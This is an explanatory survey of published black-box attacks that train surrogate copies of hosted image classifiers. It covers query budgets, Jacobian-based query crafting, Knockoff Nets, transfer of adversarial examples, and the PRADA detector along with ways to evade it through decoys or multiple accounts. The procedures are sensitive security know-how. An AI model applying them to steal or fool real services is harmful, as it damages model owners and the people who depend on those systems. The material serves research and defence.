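# How published black-box attacks built surrogate models: query budgets, data sources and attacker cost

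## What a surrogate model is and what a query budget counts

A surrogate model is a machine-learning model that an attacker trains on the answers of another model, called the target model, so that it behaves like the target. Companies often keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. A customer sends an input and gets an answer back, but never sees the numbers inside the model. Researchers call this black-box access. Each input sent and answered is a query, and training a surrogate on the answers is called model stealing or model extraction.

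Suppose a company sells access to a model that sorts photographs of animals into ten kinds. An attacker opens an ordinary paid account, submits 5,000 photographs, and trains a new model on those photographs and the labels that come back. Some attackers would stop there, because they now have a working classifier and no longer need to pay the company. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) call this motive theft in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. They call the other motive reconnaissance, where the attacker studies the copy to attack the original, for instance by finding photographs that the company's model will get wrong.

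Lowd and Meek recovered the weights of simple linear classifiers through queries in 2005, but most of the literature follows *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which applied the idea to pay-per-query prediction services. The researchers extracted four models hosted by Amazon and BigML, using 650 to 4,013 queries for each, and the copies agreed with the targets on every input tested. They had trained the target models in their own accounts. All four were logistic regressions or decision trees, which are far simpler than a modern image classifier.

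### Why the attacker wants a local copy

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. The usual way to make one relies on the model's gradient, which gives for every pixel the rate at which the model's error would rise if that pixel became a little brighter. In the fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest recipes, the attacker shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the error:

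$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\, c(F, x, y)\big)$$

Here $c(F,x,y)$ is the error of model $F$ on image $x$ with label $y$. Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, which a customer of the labelling service does not have. The attacker does have the surrogate's parameters, and so computes the altered image on the surrogate and sends it to the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) did this with classifiers of digits and traffic signs in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*.

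An image that fools the surrogate may not fool the target. When it fools both, the usual explanation is that the two models have similar decision boundaries, meaning that the predicted class changes at similar places in the input space. Papernot and colleagues also observed that their surrogates' gradients correlated with the target's, so a change to the input that increased one model's error tended to increase the other's.

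How often adversarial examples transfer between models varies widely. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), which used handwritten digits, a support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the adversarial examples made for a logistic regression, a quite different kind of classifier. A deep neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%, depending on the kind of model the examples were made for. More recent work emphasizes how similar the two models are. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that 98% of attacks transferred between models that arranged their internal features similarly, and 5% between models with unrelated arrangements. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) links transfer among these detectors strongly to shared pretraining. *Shared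 Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that a standard attack transferred only weakly between ordinary classifiers, but better between classifiers hardened by training on adversarial examples.

Researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples transfer between models, and *RobustBlack* (2024) lists more than half a dozen explanations. If examples transfer because the models are similar, an attacker has good reason to train the surrogate on the target's own answers. This should make the surrogate more like the target, but it requires queries.

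### Accuracy, fidelity and transferability

Three measures of a surrogate recur in the literature, and each measures something different. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a study of how researchers evaluate model stealing, presents them together. Here $f$ is the target, $\hat f$ is the surrogate, and $y_i$ is the true label of test input $x_i$. The bracket $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

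$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat f(x_i) = y_i\big] \qquad \text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)\big]$$

Accuracy is how often the surrogate is right. Fidelity is how often it agrees with the target, right or wrong. For transferability, let $x_i'$ be an altered version of $x_i$ that changes the surrogate's answer, so that $\hat f(x_i') \neq \hat f(x_i)$. Then

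$$\text{Transferability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i') \neq f(x_i)\big]$$

is the share of those altered inputs that change the target's answer too. (The formula printed in the 2025 paper has a slip in its last term, which compares $f(x_i')$ with itself.)

Ten invented photographs show how far apart the three can lie. Suppose that each altered photograph in the last column changes the surrogate's answer.

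| Photo | True label | Target | Surrogate | Target on altered photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | cat | dog |
| 2 | cat | cat | cat | dog |
| 3 | cat | cat | cat | dog |
| 4 | dog | dog | dog | cat |
| 5 | dog | dog | dog | cat |
| 6 | dog | dog | dog | cat |
| 7 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 8 | dog | dog | cat | dog |
| 9 | cat | dog | dog | dog |
| 10 | dog | cat | cat | cat |

The surrogate is right on photographs 1 to 7, so its accuracy is 70%. It agrees with the target on everything except photograph 8, so its fidelity is 90%. The target changes its answer on six altered photographs, which makes transferability 60%.

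A second surrogate that labels all ten photographs correctly has 100% accuracy but only 80% fidelity, because it doesn't repeat the target's two mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues point out that these goals conflict whenever the target is imperfect, since a faithful copy has to reproduce its errors. A thief may prefer the second surrogate. For reconnaissance, they argue that fidelity matters more, because more adversarial examples transfer from a copy that agrees with the target. Papernot and colleagues found no strong correlation between a surrogate's accuracy and its transferability.

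Of the three numbers, transferability is the hardest to compare across papers, partly because the score depends on the counting rule. Papernot and colleagues count every altered input that the target misclassifies. Under that rule the toy example scores 80%, which includes photographs 9 and 10, although the target misclassified them even before they were altered. Counting only the seven photographs that both models originally labelled correctly gives six out of seven, or 86%. The difference between the two scores shrinks when both models rarely err on unaltered inputs. The size of the alteration is a bigger problem, because larger changes fool more models. Oliynyk and colleagues looked at twelve papers that reported transferability and found maximum perturbations ranging from 0.01 to 0.90. They concluded that the published scores cannot be used to rank the attacks.

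Fidelity has a milder version of the same problem, because the score depends on which inputs the evaluator picks. Two models can agree on nearly every ordinary photograph and still disagree near the decision boundary, where adversarial examples lie.

### Hard labels and soft labels

A labelling service can return a hard label, which is only the top class, such as "cat", or a soft label, which gives a probability for every class, such as cat 0.62, fox 0.30, dog 0.08, and so on. Many commercial services instead return scores for only the few most likely classes.

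Soft labels give away more per query. Logistic regression is the cleanest case. For an input $x$ with $d$ features, the model returns the confidence value

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta .$$

Each confidence value from a logistic regression model gives one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknown parameters $w$ and $\beta$, so $d+1$ random queries are almost always enough to solve for the whole model. A hard label reveals only whether $w \cdot x + \beta$ is positive or negative. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the confidence values, their attacks on multiclass regressions and neural networks still worked but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

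Probabilities also help attackers copy deep networks, although these networks do not reduce to a handful of equations. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, reviewed attacks on image classifiers and report that every paper comparing probabilities with hard labels got a better surrogate from probabilities. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) explains that a small change in the input shows up in the probabilities, while the hard label changes only when the input crosses a boundary. The same paper treats hard labels as the more realistic setting, so an attack that needs probabilities is easier but may work against fewer targets.

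### What the attacker has to start with

The attacker also needs something to send. Seed data are the real inputs the attacker holds before the first query, and crafted data are inputs the attacker alters or synthesises in order to query the target. Oliynyk and colleagues, in *I Stolenly Swear*, sort attacks by four levels of access to data:

- Original data come from the same distribution as the target's training data. For the animal service, these would be photographs from the very collection the company drew on.
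- Problem-domain data fit the same task but come from elsewhere, such as animal photographs the attacker gathers from the web.
- Non-problem-domain data have nothing to do with the task: street scenes, furniture, plates of food.
- A data-free attack trains its surrogate on no real inputs at all, only on noise or generated images.

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. If a researcher splits a public dataset in two, trains the target on one half and gives the attacker the other, whether the attacker holds original data depends on the definition. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in their earlier survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, reserved the term for the data actually used to train the target, which would make the second half problem-domain data. By 2025 they had broadened it to include any sample from the same distribution. *SoK*, a survey of black-box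 attacks by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), also uses this broader boundary and classes same-distribution data as "complete overlap".

The wider definition of original data seems better for comparing budgets, because a fresh sample from the right distribution gives an attacker most of what the training set would. It also accounts for small advantages. Papernot and colleagues began one experiment with 150 digits from the test portion of the dataset used to train their target, and another with 100 digits they drew by hand on a laptop trackpad. Under the wider definition, only the first attacker held original data, though neither had seen a training image. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues classify an attack that needs even a small amount of original data as requiring it.

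"Data-free" is the more contested label. Strictly, it means that an attack uses no real data at any stage. A looser definition allows real data to train an image generator, as long as the surrogate itself learns only from the generator's output. Oliynyk and colleagues used the looser definition in their classification, but acknowledged that such attacks often rely indirectly on real images. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) instead defines an attack as data-free when the attacker does not know the target's training data.

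The choice matters when an attacker uses a ready-made generator. *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks* (2023) makes its queries with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator trained on a vast collection of real pictures. Its surrogate trains on no photographs, but the generator can already produce realistic images of cats and lorries because of training that someone else did, which the query count leaves out. Suya and colleagues similarly point out that an attacker who starts from a public pretrained surrogate benefits from whatever data went into it. "Data-free" below means that the surrogate trained on no real inputs, but where the generator came from still matters when comparing two such attacks.

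### What a query budget counts

A query budget is the maximum number of queries an attacker is allowed or willing to make, which is different from the number the attack needs. For example, if the labelling service cuts off accounts after 20,000 queries and the surrogate's fidelity stops rising after 8,000, the budget is 20,000 and the attack needs 8,000. If a paper reports only that it "used 20,000 queries", the reader can't tell whether that was the budget or the number needed.

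In *I Stolenly Swear*, Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish the query budget from the number of queries an attack needs. The budget depends on external limits, such as the service's query limits, the attacker's money, or monitoring that blocks suspicious customers, while the number needed depends on when training converges. Their 2023 survey had used the two terms as synonyms, and many papers still do. They could not determine the number needed from most of the papers they reviewed, so they recorded the largest number of queries each paper used, which is only an upper bound.

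A query count also means little without a measure of success. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) defines a $(t,q)$ attack as one that reaches fidelity $t$ within $q$ queries. For a fixed $t$, the smallest such $q$ is the number of queries needed for that level of copying. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GraphIP-Bench*, do something close to this for models that classify the nodes of a network, such as products in a shop's catalogue. They run twelve attacks at the same five budgets and report the budget at which each reaches 90% of its own best fidelity. Several attacks gained little beyond the middle of the range. A weak attack can do well on this measure because its best fidelity is low and 90% of it can be reached with few queries, so the measure should be read alongside the fidelity itself.

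Queries also differ in purpose. Construction queries are used to train the surrogate, and per-example queries are used afterwards to make or test each adversarial example. If the attacker also asks the target to label a validation set, Oliynyk and colleagues would ideally count those queries in the budget too. The distinction matters most when comparing surrogate attacks with direct query attacks, which use no surrogate and search for each adversarial example by querying the target repeatedly. According to *Adversarial Imitation Attack* (2020), a direct attack uses many queries on every example, whereas a surrogate attack uses many in training and then needs no more.

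In an invented example, a surrogate takes 6,000 queries to build and a direct attack takes 300 queries per success, so the two break even at 20 successes. If 60% of the altered images made with the surrogate also fool the target, the attacker needs about 34 images to get those 20 successes, and checking each one on the target adds 34 queries. Direct attacks need far fewer queries if the service returns full probabilities. Suya and colleagues note that many then succeed in under 100 queries when any wrong answer will do. At 100 queries per success, the break-even point rises to 60 successes. An attacker who wants only one adversarial image has little reason to build a surrogate. *SurFree* (2020), which presents a direct attack, repeats the objection that the queries used for training produce no adversarial examples.

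Raw counts mislead in one more way, since some targets are harder to copy than others. Ten thousand queries is a lot against a model that learned from 5,000 images and very little against one that learned from a million. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues therefore measure queries per target training sample:

$$\text{queries per training sample} = \frac{\text{queries sent to the target}}{\text{size of the target's training set}}$$

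Their own data-free attack, which used images from Stable Diffusion, sent at most 45,000 queries to targets trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 small training photographs. That is 0.9 queries per training sample. An older measure divides queries by the number of parameters in the target. By that measure, 45,000 queries come to about 0.009 per parameter for the smallest target, which had 5 million parameters, and about 0.002 for the two with 21 million, although all three did the same task. Dividing by training samples gives the same figure for all three, but it treats a thumbnail and a high-resolution photograph as equal, and an outsider usually cannot know how large a commercial model's training set was.

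## Digit and traffic-sign classifiers: a hundred seed images and 800 to 6,400 queries

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (circulated in 2016, presented at a security conference in 2017), Papernot and colleagues tried to fool image classifiers hosted by three companies, seeing only hard labels. They started with 100 or 150 images of handwritten digits, generated all their other queries from those, and trained surrogates on the returned labels. The hosted classifiers misclassified 79% to 98% of the adversarial examples made with the surrogates. The researchers had trained every target in their own accounts, and they disclosed the attacks to the companies. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* calls their query-generation method the seminal approach, and speech researchers later tried it on audio.

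### The training loop

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images with 784 pixels each. An attacker cannot try more than a tiny fraction of the possible images of that size. The researchers first tried sending random noise, but surrogates trained on noise did not learn, probably because noise looks nothing like a digit. They therefore altered real digits, in a procedure with five steps:

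1. Collect a small seed set, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture for the surrogate. For images this would usually be a convolutional network, whose early layers look for small local patterns.
3. Send every image that has no label yet to the target, and record the hard label that comes back.
4. Train the surrogate from scratch on all the images labelled so far.
5. Craft one new image from each image in the set, add the new images to the set, and return to step 3.

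Step 5 uses the surrogate's Jacobian, a table of derivatives with one row for each class and one column for each pixel. The row for "7" gives the rate at which the surrogate's score for "7" would change as each pixel became brighter. The attacker takes the row for the label that the target gave, keeps only the plus and minus signs, and moves every pixel by a small step $\lambda$ accordingly:

$$S_{\rho+1} = \big\{\, x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(J_F[\tilde O(x)]\big) : x \in S_\rho \,\big\} \cup S_\rho$$

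Here $S_\rho$ is the set of images after $\rho$ rounds, $J_F$ is the Jacobian of the surrogate $F$ at image $x$, and $\tilde O(x)$ is the target's label for $x$. Brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the researchers used $\lambda = 0.1$, so a pixel at 0.50 moves to 0.60 if its derivative is positive and to 0.40 if it is negative.

Papernot and colleagues named this Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. They wanted the surrogate to learn the target's decision boundaries rather than to be as accurate as possible, and they reasoned that it needed more labels along these directions because its output changes fastest there.

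Descriptions of the method differ on the direction of the step. With a positive $\lambda$, the printed formula moves an image towards higher confidence in its current label. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) instead writes the step in terms of the surrogate's error, which moves the image towards a decision boundary. Papernot and colleagues refined the method by flipping the sign of $\lambda$ every three rounds, which covers both directions, and their surrogates then agreed more often with most targets. They suggested that flipping the sign helped for a different reason, which is that after several steps in the same direction many pixels reach pure black or white and stop changing.

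### How the number of queries grows

Every image in the set produces one new image, and the old images stay, so the set doubles each round. The old labels remain valid, which means that only the new images cost queries. After $\rho$ rounds from $n$ seeds, the attacker has therefore sent

$$n \cdot 2^{\rho}$$

queries in total. Ten rounds from 100 seeds take 102,400.

To slow this growth, the researchers turned to reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a random sample of fixed size from a list of any length. The set doubles as usual for the first $\sigma$ rounds. In each later round the attacker draws only $\kappa$ images and crafts new ones from those, which brings the total to

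$$n \cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa\,(\rho - \sigma).$$

With $n=100$, $\sigma=3$, $\kappa=400$ and $\rho=10$, that is $800 + 2{,}800 = 3{,}600$ queries.

| Rounds | 100 seeds, doubling | 100 seeds, reservoir sampling | 150 seeds, doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| 3 | 800 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 2,000 | 9,600 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 3,600 | 153,600 |

When the target was a neural network, reservoir sampling reduced the number of queries with little loss of agreement. The formulas give 51,200 queries for nine rounds of doubling and 3,200 with sampling. After nine rounds, a surrogate trained by plain doubling agreed with the target on 78.01% of test digits. The alternating step raised this to 89.28%, and adding reservoir sampling lowered it to 82.90%, still above the plain method. When the target was a decision tree, agreement fell from 62.75% with the plain method to 48.62%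 with both refinements.

The paper gives a figure of 6,400 queries, or $100 \times 2^6$, for its best-known experiment, an attack on a classifier hosted by a company called MetaMind. That figure fits the surrogate that began with 100 seed images, but the more successful surrogate began with 150, and six doublings of 150 make 9,600. The traffic-sign surrogates began with 500 or 1,000 images and also went through six rounds. The paper gives no query count for them, but the same formula yields 32,000 and 64,000.

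Even these larger query counts are small compared with the number needed to recover a network's exact parameters. Papernot and colleagues point out that Tramèr's team needed 108,200 hard-label queries to recover a network with 2,225 parameters, whereas 2,000 queries were enough to train surrogates with over 100,000 parameters and use them to craft adversarial examples that could mislead the target. The surrogates were not guaranteed to be accurate.

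### Results against hosted classifiers

MetaMind's service automatically trained classifiers on data that customers uploaded. The researchers gave it 50,000 MNIST training images and, 36 hours later, had a target classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They then trained two surrogates, one from the 150 test-set digits and one from the 100 hand-drawn digits.

After six rounds the first surrogate was 81.20% accurate and the second 67.00%, both poor scores for MNIST. The researchers then altered all 10,000 test digits with the fast gradient sign method at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The target misclassified 84.24% of the images made with the first surrogate and 78.72% of those made with the second, so the attack did not need images from the target's own collection.

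For the Amazon and Google classifiers, the researchers started from 100 test-set digits and tried two kinds of surrogate, a neural network and a logistic regression. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that each company's classifier misclassified, again at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The middle row uses both the alternating step and reservoir sampling.

| Construction queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
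|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The logistic regression surrogates did well after only 800 queries, partly because such a simple model stops improving sooner. Against Amazon, another 5,600 queries added a quarter of a percentage point.

Two features of these targets made the attacks look more effective. Both classifiers misread about 8% of the digits before anyone altered them, and the researchers' counting rule includes those errors. Amazon's documentation also showed that its classifier was a logistic regression, which is unusually easy to fool. In their companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues trained five logistic regressions on separate sets of 10,000 digits. More than 94% of the adversarial examples made on any one of them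 fooled the others at the same $\varepsilon$, without any queries. An attacker who already held 10,000 labelled digits could probably have come close to the Amazon result without querying Amazon, so the 800 queries mainly replaced the work of collecting and labelling data.

For the traffic-sign target, the researchers trained a network on their own machine to recognise 43 German signs. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, between 64.24% and 69.03% of the adversarial examples transferred.

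### Why inaccurate surrogates still worked

The traffic-sign experiment showed most clearly that a more accurate surrogate does not always produce adversarial examples that transfer better. A surrogate started from 500 images was 60.12% accurate, compared with 71.42% for two started from 1,000, but its adversarial examples transferred about as well or better. Papernot and colleagues therefore saw no strong correlation between accuracy and transferability.

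Their own calibration tests on digits complicate that conclusion. They trained nine surrogates with different architectures. The one that matched the target's architecture had the highest accuracy and transferability, and the three without convolutional layers had the lowest. Among the other five, accuracy ranged from 75% to 79% and transferability from 61% to 66%, with no clear relationship between the two. A badly chosen architecture seems to hurt both measures, but an attacker can learn very little about transferability from small differences in accuracy.

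The fast gradient sign method helps explain why. Let $g_i$ be the target's gradient at pixel $i$ and $\hat g_i$ the surrogate's. For a small $\varepsilon$, altering the image on the surrogate changes the target's error by approximately

$$\varepsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sgn}(\hat g_i)\, g_i .$$

Each pixel where the two gradients have the same sign adds to the target's error, and each mismatch subtracts from it. The sum doesn't depend on whether the surrogate labels the image correctly, so a poor classifier can still give the right sign for most of the important pixels. Papernot and colleagues compared the signs and found that matches were most common near the centre of the image, where the digit is, and became more common as training went on. Attacks built on surrogates with fewer matches also transferred worse.

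*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar account for attackers who cannot query the target at all. It derives an upper bound on the success of a transfer attack and tests the factors in that bound on digits, faces and Android malware. Success depended on the size of the target's gradients, how closely the surrogate's gradients aligned with them, and how erratically the surrogate's error changed with the input. Simpler surrogates often did better because their error varies more smoothly, so the attacker is less likely to settle on an alteration that works only on the surrogate. The attacker cannot change the size of the target's gradients, even with extra queries.

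Other summary scores are no more reliable. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) used defended classifiers of small photographs to test whether robust surrogates produce more transferable examples. It found only weak or moderate correlations, positive for some attacks and negative for others. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) reports that surrogates with similar fidelity can disagree on different inputs, but it leaves open the question of how adversarial examples transfer.

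The size of the alteration affected transfer much more than the surrogate's accuracy did. In one calibration test by Papernot and colleagues, with the same surrogate and queries, 22.35% of adversarial examples transferred at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and 85.22% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Even $\varepsilon = 0.3$ can turn a black background almost a third of the way to white, which is much more noticeable than the changes usually called "imperceptible". The researchers considered this acceptable because people can still read a digit on a grey, speckled background.

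None of the hosted targets had a working defence. When the researchers trained their own target on adversarial examples with perturbations of size 0.3, only 1.31% of the adversarial examples made with the surrogate at that size fooled it.

The task was also easy. MNIST has ten classes, plain backgrounds and centred digits, so a hundred examples cover much of the variation. Juuti and colleagues queried the target with 100 seed digits, crafted no further queries, and tuned the surrogate's training more carefully. The surrogate agreed with the target on 82.9% of test digits, compared with 40.0% under the original training settings, a gain that might otherwise have been attributed to several thousand more queries.

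### Re-tests on stronger targets

Later researchers got lower transfer rates from the same method. *ZOO* (2017), which presents a direct query attack, used the surrogate method as a baseline with 150 seeds and five rounds, or 4,800 queries by the doubling formula. Only 40.6% of the altered digits fooled the target, even though $\varepsilon$ was 0.4 and the surrogate had the target's exact architecture. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, the rate was 76.1%, but it fell to 25.3% when the adversarial examples came from a method that adds much less noise.

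Juuti and colleagues re-tested the original method more thoroughly. They ran it for ten rounds from 100 seeds, a budget of 102,400 queries, against ten digit classifiers with an average accuracy of 98%. The surrogates reached 95.1% agreement with the targets. But with a maximum change of 64/255, or about 0.25, the fast gradient sign method fooled the targets only 24.4% of the time. Random noise of the same size fooled them 7.5% of the time.

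That 24.4% is close to the 22.35% that the original calibration test reached at the same $\varepsilon$ with about a tenth as many queries. The comparison is rough because the targets differed, but it suggests that the high early rates were due more to large alterations and weak targets than to the surrogates' quality. When the researchers split the alteration into eleven smaller steps and recomputed the gradient at each, transferability rose to 57.4% with no further construction queries.

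Juuti and colleagues then changed how the attack crafts its queries. In a small two-dimensional test, they saw that the original steps all move towards the nearest decision boundary, so the crafted points start to cluster and their labels add little new information. In the new version, the attacker picks a wrong class at random for each image and moves the image towards it in several small steps, which spreads the queries across more of the target's boundaries. They also tried shifting each colour channel up or down at random, which needs no gradients.

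The main measure of these attacks was targeted transfer, in which the target model must output the specific wrong class the attacker chose. This is harder than causing an arbitrary error. The query budgets were 102,400 for digits and 110,880 for traffic signs.

| Attack | Digits: agreement | Digits: targeted transfer | Signs: agreement | Signs: targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | 95.1% | 10.6% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
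| Steps towards random classes | 97.9% | 39.3% | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| Random colour shifts | not given | not given | 62.5% | 27.5% |

On digits, the new queries and tuned training raised agreement with the target by less than 3 percentage points but nearly quadrupled targeted transfer. On traffic signs, colour shifts produced the surrogate that agreed with the target most often, while steps towards random classes produced the one whose adversarial examples transferred best. For the same query budget, the best choice of queries therefore depends on whether the attacker wants a working classifier or adversarial examples.

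The 16.9% agreement on signs is also a reason to doubt the 71.42% accuracy in the original paper. The German collection contains up to 30 photographs of each physical sign, taken at different distances. Juuti and colleagues kept any sign from appearing in both the attacker's images and the test images. The original experiment did not, so its surrogates may have been tested on near-copies of their seed images. Juuti and colleagues also gave rare signs the same weight as common ones in their score, which probably explains some of the gap.

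Juuti and colleagues also revised the earlier finding that the choice of architecture hardly matters. They paired targets and surrogates of five different depths, and a mismatch in depth reduced transferability in 19 of 20 combinations, often by more than half.

### Detecting crafted queries

PRADA is also the name of the detector that Juuti and colleagues built to catch these attacks. It compares a customer's queries with one another, because a single crafted digit may look harmless. For each new image, the detector finds the nearest earlier image that the target placed in the same class and records the distance between them. For an ordinary customer, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker's crafted images lie a set distance from the images they were made from. With 784 pixels and a step of 0.1, that distance is $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$, or less if some pixels hit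 black or white. The attacker's recorded distances therefore bunch around a few values.

Once a customer has sent 100 queries, the detector applies the Shapiro-Wilk test, which scores how closely a set of numbers fits a bell curve, and raises an alarm when the score drops below a threshold. It detected the original attack on digits after 120 queries, 20 of them crafted, and on traffic signs after 430. Simulated ordinary customers of the digit classifier set off no false alarms.

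Traffic signs were harder to protect. One threshold missed the attack that steps towards random classes, because its larger steps happened to produce natural-looking distances. A stricter threshold caught the attack after 440 queries, but it also caused many false alarms in a simulation of an honest customer sending nearly identical photographs as a car approaches a sign.

An attacker can also hide crafted queries among decoys. Juuti and colleagues estimated that 1,600 attack queries on the digit classifier would need at least 14,274 decoys, raising the total almost tenfold. Suitable decoys were hard to produce, and several simple approaches failed. Spreading the queries over many accounts is easier, since the detector examines each customer separately. Papernot and colleagues had already suggested that colluding users could do this.

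An attack that needs 6,400 queries would set off this kind of monitoring within the first few hundred, so the early budgets are optimistic for an attacker with a single account. Monitoring offers less protection against the tuned surrogate with 82.9% agreement, which was trained on 100 real digits and needed no crafted queries. That surrogate copied the classifier fairly well, but only 6.5% of its targeted adversarial examples transferred.

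### The same attacks in 2026

In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (October 2026), Moshruba and Parsa ran the original method and three of the PRADA attacks with a budget of 102,400 queries. They compared ordinary networks with spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses over time. Their spiking targets converted each pixel's brightness into random pulses, so the same image could receive different labels on repeated queries. Each attack began with ten images per class from the training set.

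The ordinary digit classifier provides the best available data on the effect of extra queries. With the original method, the surrogate agreed with the target on about 72% of test digits after the 100 seed queries, 89.8% after 800, and 96.3% after the full budget. The last 101,600 queries added 6.5 percentage points. These results support the early claim that 800 queries produce a usable copy of a digit classifier. Transferability was again lower than in 2016, at 52.7% after the full budget, with a maximum change of 64/255 in eleven steps.

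The spiking digit classifier was harder to copy. Agreement stopped improving at about 90%, and only 24.5% of the adversarial examples changed the target's label. Most of the protection against adversarial examples came from randomness in the labels. When the attacker sent each image five times and kept the most common answer, the rate rose to 63.6%, although some of those label changes were random rather than caused by the alteration. Repetition left only 20,480 distinct images within the budget, so cleaner labels helped this attacker more than additional images would have. Agreement on ordinary test digits did not improve, and the researchers could not explain the remaining gap.

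None of the four attacks produced a close copy of a photograph classifier. On CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes but shows animals and vehicles against varied backgrounds, final agreement between surrogate and target was between 23% and 38% for both kinds of target. The original method reached 24.4% against the ordinary network, after the same 102,400 queries that had given 96% on digits. Still, 43.7% of the adversarial examples made on that surrogate changed the target's label. Repeatedly altering a hundred photographs gave the surrogate too little variety to learn to recognise new ones.

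## Image classifiers copied with unrelated photographs: Knockoff Nets

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) queried the target with tens of thousands of ordinary photographs from public collections, rather than crafting queries from a few seed images. Most of the photographs were unrelated to the target's task. After 60,000 queries with randomly chosen photographs, their surrogates had 81% to 96% of the target's accuracy. The researchers wanted a working copy, so they measured accuracy and did not test whether adversarial examples transfer.

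The attacker in this study knows very little. The target returns a probability for every class, but the attacker does not know its architecture, its training data or what the classes mean. A bird classifier, for instance, returns 200 numbers with no species names attached. The attack has three steps:

1. Pick a large public collection of photographs as the query pool.
2. Send some of them to the target and record the probabilities that come back.
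3. Take a network already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and train it further until its probabilities match the recorded ones.

In the third step, the attacker minimises the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the surrogate's probabilities fit the target's:

$$L(y, \hat y) = -\sum_k y_k \ln \hat y_k$$

Here $y_k$ is the target's probability for class $k$ and $\hat y_k$ is the surrogate's.

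Many of the recorded answers make no sense to a person. A classifier of general objects gave one ImageNet photograph a 65% probability of being a Buddha and 7% of being a boxing glove, although ImageNet has no Buddha category. The surrogate can still learn from such answers, probably because its earlier training taught it to recognize shapes and textures, and it can learn from the probabilities how the target responds to them. Orekondy and colleagues found that surrogates did better on classes that also appeared in the pool of query photographs, but still did well on the others.

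### Choosing which photographs to send

The simplest strategy picks photographs at random, which wastes queries if the attacker sends a bird classifier thousands of dogs. The adaptive strategy learns from the target's answers which kinds of photograph are worth sending. It needs a category label for each photograph in the pool, such as "goldfinch", and the researchers arranged these categories in a tree with broad groups such as birds above the specific ones. To pick the next photographs, the attacker starts at the top of the tree and draws one branch at each level, with probability

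$$\pi_t(z) = \frac{e^{H_t(z)}}{\sum_{z'} e^{H_t(z')}}$$

where $H_t(z)$ is the current preference for branch $z$ and the sum runs over that branch and its siblings. Every category starts out equally likely. When the target answers, the attacker computes a reward $r_t$, subtracts the recent average $\bar r_t$, and multiplies the difference by a step size $\alpha$:

$$\delta_t = \alpha\,(r_t - \bar r_t)$$

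After an above-average reward, the preference for the chosen branch $z_t$ rises by $\delta_t\,(1 - \pi_t(z_t))$ and the preference for each sibling $z'$ falls by $\delta_t\,\pi_t(z')$. A below-average reward does the reverse. The step size shrinks as the attacker draws a branch more often. This is the standard gradient bandit algorithm. The paper's formula also raises the siblings' preferences, apparently by mistake. With two equally likely branches, it would change both preferences by the same amount, so the attacker would learn nothing.

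The researchers tried three rewards:

- Certainty is the gap between the target's two highest probabilities. A confident answer suggests that the photograph resembles the target's training data.
- Diversity is $\sum_k \max(0,\, y_k - \bar y_k)$, where $\bar y_k$ is the recent average probability for class $k$. It discourages the attacker from sending one kind of photograph over and over.
- Loss is the cross-entropy between the two models' answers, which is high where the surrogate still imitates the target badly.

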